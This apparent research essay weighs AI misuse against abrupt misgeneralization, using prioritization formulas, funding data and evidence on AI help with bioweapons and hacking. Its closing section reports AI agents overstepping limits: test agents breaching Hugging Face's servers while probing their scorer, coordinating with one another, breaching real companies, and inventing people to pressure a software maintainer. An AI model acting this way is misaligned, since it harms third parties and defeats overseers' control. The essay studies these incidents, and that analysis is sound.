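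The appendix still treats both risks as existential, and this doesn't suit misuse, since civilization could rebuild after most attacks. The formula needs another factor, *d*, for the chance that a problem causes a permanent loss if nobody solves it. With M for misuse and G for abrupt misgeneralization, it becomes:

v(M)/v(G) = p(M)/p(G) × d(M)/d(G) × n(M)/n(G) × r(G)/r(M)

The table applies it to two invented cases. In both, misuse comes first and is twice as likely as abrupt misgeneralization, but a tenth as likely to cause a permanent loss if unsolved. Work done now on misuse is also twice as useful, because people understand it better. The cases differ only in the time between the two problems.

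| | Long gap | Short gap |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(M)/p(G) | 2 | 2 |
| Permanence, d(M)/d(G) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Foresight, n(M)/n(G) | 2 | 2 |
| Total work, r(G)/r(M) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Value of work on misuse against work on misgeneralization | 2 | 0.2 |

If abrupt misgeneralization arrives long after misuse, it eventually gets five times as much work as misuse, and an extra unit of work on misuse is twice as valuable as one on abrupt misgeneralization. If it arrives soon after misuse, it gets only half as much work, because fewer people work on it each year and they have little extra time. An extra unit of work on it is then five times as valuable as one on misuse. Misuse arrives first in both cases, so the length of the gap between them matters more than the order.

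When spending on a problem is growing quickly, a few more years can greatly increase the total spent before the problem arrives. Suppose spending starts at $100 million a year and doubles annually. If the problem arrives after two years, $300 million will have been spent on it. If it arrives after five, the total will be $3.1 billion, more than ten times as much.

Nobody knows how long the gap will be, and averaging the two totals would be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt points out that the calculation needs the expected value of 1/*r*, not of *r*. If the long and short gaps are equally likely, the average of 5 and 0.5 is 2.75. Multiplying that by the other three ratios (2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4) gives 1.1, slightly in favour of misuse. The correct method divides 0.4 by the average of 1/5 and 1/0.5, which is also 1.1. The result is about 0.36, so work on abrupt misgeneralization is nearly three times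 as valuable as work on misuse.

The short gap counts for so much because extra work achieves the most when little would otherwise be done. With these figures, a one-in-nine chance of a short gap is enough to make the two kinds of work equally valuable. So someone who thinks Soares is probably wrong about a sudden jump could still have good reason to prepare for one.

For the same reason, having AI systems do most of the later safety research helps only a little. If they raised the total work in the long-gap case from 5 to 50, the result at even odds would rise from 0.36 to 0.40. To make a bigger difference, they would also have to help in the short-gap case, where they would have much less time.

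Under exponential growth, the likelihood and permanence ratios in the second model multiply to 0.2, so extra work on misuse is more valuable only if people have already done more than five times as much work on abrupt misgeneralization. That seems doubtful if *h* for misuse includes everything relevant that biologists and computer security specialists have learned over the decades.

These results depend heavily on the permanence ratio, which leaves out deaths in a plague that civilization survives. Anyone who thinks those deaths should count can use a higher ratio for misuse, but in the short-gap case it would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 before work on misuse became as valuable as work on abrupt misgeneralization.

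### Where the formula could mislead

Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of both models depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. That assumption is reasonable when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, but they may know enough to rule out an easy solution. Suppose abrupt misgeneralization needs at least 1,000 researcher-years and a short gap allows only 500. One more researcher-year then achieves nothing, though the formula would give it a high value because the total is small.

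Soares's estimates suggest a problem of roughly this kind. If he is right about the difficulty, the calculation is a poor argument for hiring another researcher to prepare for a short gap. Lengthening the gap would make more sense, and he and Yudkowsky hope to do that by halting frontier AI development. People who think the problem is hard but not hopeless have the strongest reason to do research that prepares for a short gap.

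The formula also doesn't account for steps that must be done in order. It counts a thousand people working for one year the same as a hundred people working for ten, although only the smaller group would have time to complete a long sequence of steps. The formula therefore overstates how useful the work done in a short gap would be. The need to work in sequence is also a reason to start early on whichever problem has more steps.

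Misuse is hard to solve permanently, because safeguards need constant attention as developers release new models and attackers find ways round the old defences. Some of the work on misuse therefore has to happen near the time of each release, even if another problem deserves more money overall. A proof that a training method preserves an AI system's aims, by contrast, might remain useful indefinitely.

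Finally, the formula treats the two kinds of work as separate, so it leaves out any benefit misuse research has for abrupt misgeneralization and any harm that work on one problem does to the other. It also estimates the value of an average unit of work, but Cotton-Barratt says that anyone choosing between actual projects should estimate how much each one could achieve for its cost. That could easily matter more than a factor of two.

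### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends prioritising risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp", other things being equal. A risk is sudden if its damage unfolds quickly, leaving the public and governments little time to react. It is sharp if smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as warnings.

His reasons for favouring risks that arrive soon resemble the terms in Cotton-Barratt's formula. People can deal with later risks later, and they will probably have more resources by then because humanity will be more powerful and more aware of the danger. In the formula, both reasons increase the total work on a later problem. People can also see more clearly what to do about a risk that is already close, which in the formula makes present work on a later problem less useful.

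Misuse arriving sooner is a reason to prioritize it, but abrupt misgeneralization is more sudden and sharp, which is a reason to prioritize that instead. Ord gives climate change as an example of a danger that unfolds slowly enough for people to respond. Soares describes an abrupt failure with little warning. Criminals have already used AI for many smaller attacks that defenders can study. Biological misuse is a partial exception, because an engineered pandemic could spread very quickly, and the first serious attack might also be the worst.

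Ord doesn't say how to weigh these qualities when they conflict. Four reviewers make this criticism in *A Critique of The Precipice*. They imagine one person who puts AI first because it is the most likely existential risk and would come without warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. The reviewers see no principled way to settle the argument, and they worry that people will emphasize whichever quality supports the conclusion they already hold. Supporters and critics of the misuse-first view could easily do the same.

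The formula resolves part of this conflict. A commenter in the forum discussion *How to factor urgency when comparing problems* suggests treating urgency as a kind of neglectedness that takes future work into account. If a problem arrives soon, people have less time to work on it, and if it arrives abruptly, no warning will persuade more of them to join in. Both effects change the same quantity, *r*, so someone who has already allowed for a lack of warnings when estimating the total work should not give abrupt misgeneralization extra priority for being abrupt.

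Suddenness is different because it affects what people can do once the disaster has begun. A slow failure that people could still stop halfway through would be less likely to cause a permanent loss. Suddenness therefore belongs in the permanence factor *d*, and anyone who already thinks people could not recover from an AI takeover has probably accounted for it there.

### Who works on each problem

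Using the formula properly requires knowing how much work each problem gets now and will get in future. Published figures mostly cover AI safety as a whole, which includes research on both misuse and misalignment. The clearest comparison comes from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its spending on each field.

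| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In both 2024 and 2025, the AI work received between five and six times as much funding as biosecurity. Both budgets are growing very fast. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

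Under Ord's Principle of Proportionality, the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk, provided the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is easier to reduce. Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, which would mean spending three dollars on AI for every dollar spent on pandemics. Coefficient Giving's budget leans further towards AI than that.

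*A Critique of The Precipice* credits an article by Cotton-Barratt with the principle that spending should be proportional to risk. The article stated it as a conjecture without proof, but it does follow if returns to spending are logarithmic and a risk's share of the total represents its likelihood and permanence. An extra dollar spent on a risk is then worth that share divided by the total spending on the risk. Moving money to risks where this value is higher helps until the values are equal, which happens when spending is proportional to risk.

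The reviewers also doubt that the risks are equally tractable. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Cotton-Barratt's appendix allows for this difference, but its effect is limited. If the work needed could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude for AI and three for biosecurity, a given percentage increase in biosecurity work is worth twice as much as the same increase in AI work. That would change the ideal ratio of AI to biosecurity work from 3:1 to 1.5:1.

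However, the principle applies to the world's total spending, not to each funder's budget. Governments and hospitals pay for defences against pandemics, companies pay for computer security, and AI developers pay for their own misuse safeguards. A philanthropist who gives most of their money to AI safety could be making up for how little others spend on it. Only part of the money for AI safety goes to misalignment, and only part of that goes to its abrupt form.

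Other funders' accounts have the same problem. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a best guess of about $1.7 billion for what the five largest funders in its table will spend on AI safety in 2026, up from about $525 million in 2025, with some possible double counting. These funders include the OpenAI Foundation, whose work on AI resilience covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as model safety, and Macroscopic, which lists preventing AI misuse among its aims. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away about $34 million, with 86 per cent going to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. Some of the organizations it supports work in several fields, so the figure for each field is the average of a minimum and a maximum.

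Cotton-Barratt suggested that people's preference for close, concrete problems and their fear of looking silly might distort these choices. He thought the fear of looking silly would discourage preparation for early AI, because few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste afterwards. Both tendencies favour misuse here, since its dangers are easier to picture and someone who prepares for abrupt misgeneralization may never see any sign of it. The philanthropic figures don't show an obvious preference for misuse, but there could still be one within AI safety.

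*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related policy, research and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The author counted staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and several readers thought the estimates were too low. One pointed out that the author had repeatedly raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

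The technical list sorts organizations by method, such as interpretability or testing, rather than by the danger they address, but two of its smaller categories give some idea of the balance. Five organizations with a total of 21 staff work on AI security, which includes protecting AI systems against people who try to abuse them. Three organizations with a total of eight staff are still active in agent foundations, the basic theory of how minds and goals work, which Soares considers most neglected.

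## Whether AI already helps people make biological weapons

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that, without new safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps to making a biological weapon within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026. AI systems now outperform typical experts on some computer-based biology tasks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have treated some of their models as if those models could help people make known biological weapons. But in the one large test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, those with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

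### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other tools. Most tests measure how well a model answers questions, which doesn't show whether a beginner could use the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of producing a virus.

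The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. Participants then received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

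Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it. Both rates were far below what anyone had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and people with strong forecasting records | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

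Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The people who used AI most did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

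### What a trial of this size can rule out

The trial found no significant difference in the core sequence, but only nine people completed it, so a few lucky or unlucky participants could have changed the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

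Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance. It also estimates how much AI helps with a single task, not with making a whole weapon.

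The trial rules out a very large effect on the core sequence. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The experts had forecast a rise of 15 points, which was too high for these models and these novices.

But Hong and colleagues warn against using this result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, specialized biology tools or more practice with AI could increase the uplift. On the other hand, they simplified some tasks and gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

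### Whether newer models would help more

Many people explain the result by tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from laboratory work and is hard to put into text. Another explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for evidence in the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a decision about materials that participants could make entirely at a computer.

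The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 people in the group completed the task. The success rate at the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) that follows from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual part anyway.

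They think later trials could find more uplift, because they also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial, from November 2026, that involved only planning. Novices had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was small, that one participant's result was very different from the rest and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial compared the two models only with each other, so it cannot show how much either improves on an internet search.

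AI helps more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI agents can also do some of this work on their own. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three computer-based biology tasks, although the agents did less well when they had to reason about something new. The 4.16 can't be compared directly with the 1.4 from the laboratory, because the first measures correct answers and the second measures completed work. Still, both results suggest that the physical work is now a novice's main obstacle.

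Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much protection that obstacle gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the low success rates in the trial suggest that many beginners find even simplified work very hard. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that how much AI helps along the whole pathway is very hard to test.

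### What the developers decided

A developer has to choose safeguards before anyone knows what people will do with a model. It usually sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against help with weapons. Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision" because the tests described in the model's *System card* could not rule out uplift at the level named in its policy.

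In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as "High" for biology. The company had already warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial that same summer, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models their participants could use. A model can therefore be capable enough to require stronger safeguards without measurably helping novices in a laboratory. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic made a mistake, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, and a trial with nine successes could not rule out modest uplift either.

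Anthropic has since distinguished between models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1") and models that could help them make novel ones ("CB-2"). In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It reached the same conclusions about both levels for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

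These classifications also depend on who is asking for help. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same summer, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. A state laboratory might gain much more from the same model, because its staff can recognize a mistake and already have the equipment.

The decision about novel weapons is especially hard to check. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, pointed out that Anthropic relies heavily on labour-intensive tests. These are slow to repeat for every new model.

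People also disagree about what counts as novel. Researchers reported in 2025 that an AI model trained on genetic sequences had designed new viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) objects that the model's training data included many close relatives of the virus it was supposed to invent. The blogger compares the model to a system that reads 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and then produces a poem about a sailor and an albatross. If that criticism is right, this well-known example is poor evidence that AI can already design a new pathogen.

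### From test scores to the risk of an attack

Even with a reliable measure of uplift, we would not know how likely an attack is. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate that likelihood for one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti wrote the report at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, and was later a senior author on the Hong trial.

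He starts with the number of people with various levels of scientific training. He then estimates what share of them could make a virus, how many would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. To see what AI might change, he supposes it enables another 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his model and gave their own estimates.

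| | Without this AI help | With it, and no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers' yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti's expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

If Righetti's central estimates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would rise from about 1.5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. That would justify expensive safeguards, even though there would most likely still be no such epidemic. But the ranges in brackets are very wide, and the estimates rely heavily on judgement because there have been almost no such attacks.

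One of those judgements is Righetti's assumption that a person with a doctorate in laboratory biology is more likely to try to make a virus in a given year than someone with less training. Amodei suspects that skilled people are less likely to want to commit mass murder. Both could be right, since a biologist who does want to kill may be more likely to choose a virus. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because most of the newly capable people have less training and are therefore assumed to be less likely to try.

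The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's scenario, because a rise of 10 percentage points lies outside the interval calculated from the trial's results. However, the tasks were easier than making a real virus, and most participants had not yet graduated. Much smaller effects could still matter. Righetti's model includes about 20 million people with a science or engineering degree, and he estimates that about 1 per cent of them could already make a virus in a laboratory. If AI raised this to 2 per cent, 200,000 more people would have the ability. A trial with 153 participants would almost certainly miss a rise that small.

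### Who has tried to use AI for this

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the five cases involved the company's most capable models.

The users were mainly researchers rather than novices, and their questions can also have legitimate uses, such as preparing vaccines. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that person from using its stronger models, and the company judged that AI had given only limited uplift. In another case, a classifier blocked help with a grant application connected to a military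 research institute. The applicants were using an intermediary service that could pass refused requests to models with weaker safeguards.

It was not always clear whether anyone intended harm. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, adds that Anthropic found about 35 worrying research cases during a 30-day review, and that it rates the current risk of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons as low but not zero. These cases show that people are using AI for dangerous research, but not that AI has enabled anyone to make a weapon.

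In at least one suspected terrorist plot, the suspects allegedly asked chatbots about making a toxin. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on Guardian reporting, describes the police investigation in India into a doctor and others. It isn't clear whether the chatbots' answers helped them. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, expects AI to amplify the expertise that well-equipped organizations already have. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and he wants to keep their researchers away from the most capable models.

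The argument about early misuse changes if AI mostly helps skilled teams. Amodei's example was an attacker who wants to make a biological weapon but doesn't know how. If AI mostly helps people who already have the skills, far fewer people would become dangerous, but they could use it to make worse weapons. They would also need less step-by-step teaching and more of the help with novel weapons that Anthropic thinks its models cannot yet give.

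The lack of a known AI-assisted biological attack is only modestly reassuring, because safeguards may have stopped some people, others may have tried and failed, and very few may want to try. Guerra and her colleagues found that removing the safeguards from openly available models was cheap and easy, and that these models were nearly as capable as the leading ones, so companies' safeguards cannot explain the lack of attacks for long. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started or carried out a biological weapons project on its own.

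### Guns and explosives

Terrorists may be more likely to use AI for ordinary attacks than for biological weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies makes this case in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many attacks fail because the attackers are incompetent or badly organized. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

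Police described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Brobst also cites research on how Boko Haram, an extremist group based in Nigeria, uses AI to plan attacks and fix weapons. But the attackers might have found the same information elsewhere, as the Boston bombers did in a magazine, and nobody has measured how much AI helped.

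Brobst wants developers to give conventional attacks about as much attention as weapons of mass destruction, and to consider how likely a threat is as well as how large. If conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI makes it 25 per cent deadlier, 2,000 more people would die each year. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, but that averages many years without an epidemic and a few in which one might kill millions. Better safeguards against conventional attacks could therefore save lives sooner and more predictably, even if the larger danger is biological.

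Amodei ranked risks by severity as well as by how soon they would arrive. If timing alone set priorities, explosives would come before pathogens. His critics also consider severity when they rank an AI takeover above both.

### Amodei's forecast three years later

Amodei's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he predicted a substantial risk of an attack rather than an attack, and the forecast applied only if developers added no safeguards. They did add safeguards, so the lack of an attack does not refute him. A fairer test is whether a model without safeguards could supply every missing step that requires specialist knowledge.

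After two years, the answer was no. The trial began in June 2025 and used the best available models with their classifiers off, yet they often gave novices the wrong advice about a choice that required only a computer. A year later, the answer was less clear. Models had improved, and Anthropic was treating its best ones as capable of helping with known weapons, but nobody had shown a novice completing the laboratory work with a model's help. In June 2026 Amodei still described biological risks as yet to come. He was right about the direction of progress, but two years was too soon, and the evidence does not show that three was enough.

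If AI doesn't give novices substantial help until the models of 2026 or 2027, biological misuse may precede abrupt misgeneralization by less time than his testimony suggested, unless abrupt misgeneralization is also further away. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, a shorter gap would strengthen the case for working on both now.

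## Hacking by malicious users and by AI agents acting without permission

AI systems have broken into computer networks both for criminals who asked them to and without permission while doing other tasks. Investigators have dated these events, so computer security is one of the few areas where we can check whether misuse came first. In the closest comparison, misuse came about seven months before unauthorized action by an AI agent. Abrupt misgeneralization would be a different and far worse failure than unauthorized action, and there is no known case of it.

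### Attacks that people ordered

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

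Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale attack with so little human involvement. However, it could see only how people used its own models, so an earlier case involving another company's model may have gone unnoticed. In June 2025 Anthropic had identified another hacking operation that used Claude, but people directed that one closely. In the September operation, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the spies still had to check its claims.

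A state-backed group already has skilled hackers, so this case is weak evidence about what AI does for beginners. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a more relevant case, in which a novice breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which did the legwork. But he was still a novice and left large holes in his own work.

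In November 2026, the non-profit Malbear Labs reported a similar operation that used a Chinese model, DeepSeek Flash, after someone had disabled its safeguards. According to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, the agent attacked a European telecoms company and 13 affiliated firms, and gained access to millions of medical records. It refused no instructions in more than 70 sessions over two weeks. The operator mostly checked on progress and set the next goal. Anna Pham, who founded Malbear Labs, stressed that the agent did exactly what its operator wanted and had not gone rogue. She thought it achieved more in two weeks than the operator could have without a team.

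IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports an even faster attack, in which a group of agents stole and encrypted a company's data in 14 minutes. That account comes from one security expert, David Kennedy, and nobody has independently verified it.

An AI agent can carry out a hack as well as advise on it, whereas a novice who gets good advice on biology still has to do the laboratory work. This helps to explain why AI has already made some unskilled people dangerous in hacking, while there is no public evidence that it has done so in biology.

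### How capable the models are

Whether a real attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill and the victim's defences as well as on the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability more directly. In one of its tests, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one test network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts on that network and three of ten on a second network that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts.

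The rise from three to six could be luck. Under a standard statistical test, two equally good versions would have about a 37 per cent chance of differing by at least that much. The result on the second network is better evidence of progress. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulated networks in the April tests had no active defenders or security monitoring. A well-protected company might have stopped the same attack.

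A few months later, in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that its coming Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the capability threshold above "High". The rating describes what the model could do, not whether anyone had used it in an attack.

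### Attacks that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in an environment it thought was sealed off from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

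*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

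Many of the agents were working on exercises that had no solution. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any exercise, but they had also read that the automatic scorer would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in would not have improved the agents' scores.

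The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. The investigators' counts are approximate because they had to rely on AI tools to read most of the very long records, and some activity was missing from their data.

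After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact knew nothing about them. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts the three breaches between April and July.

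It is less clear that these breaches were unauthorized agent actions. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a target, set no limits on where to look, and said that it had no internet access, when a mistake had in fact left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. However, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and none of the runs stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

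AISI had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity three days after it began, stopped all the runs within about an hour, and found no resulting harm.

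Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). Those rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, AISI's instructions also wrongly led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

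By autumn, such incidents were no longer confined to large institutions. On 25 October, an AI security tool that one researcher was testing got into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, and took customers' contact details and correspondence. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), an employee noticed only on 30 October, after the mass download had ended. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and claimed to have deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that the researcher's tool had carried out the attack, but how it left its test environment is not public. If the researcher had meant the tool to attack WorkOS, this would be a case of misuse.

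### How long the gap was

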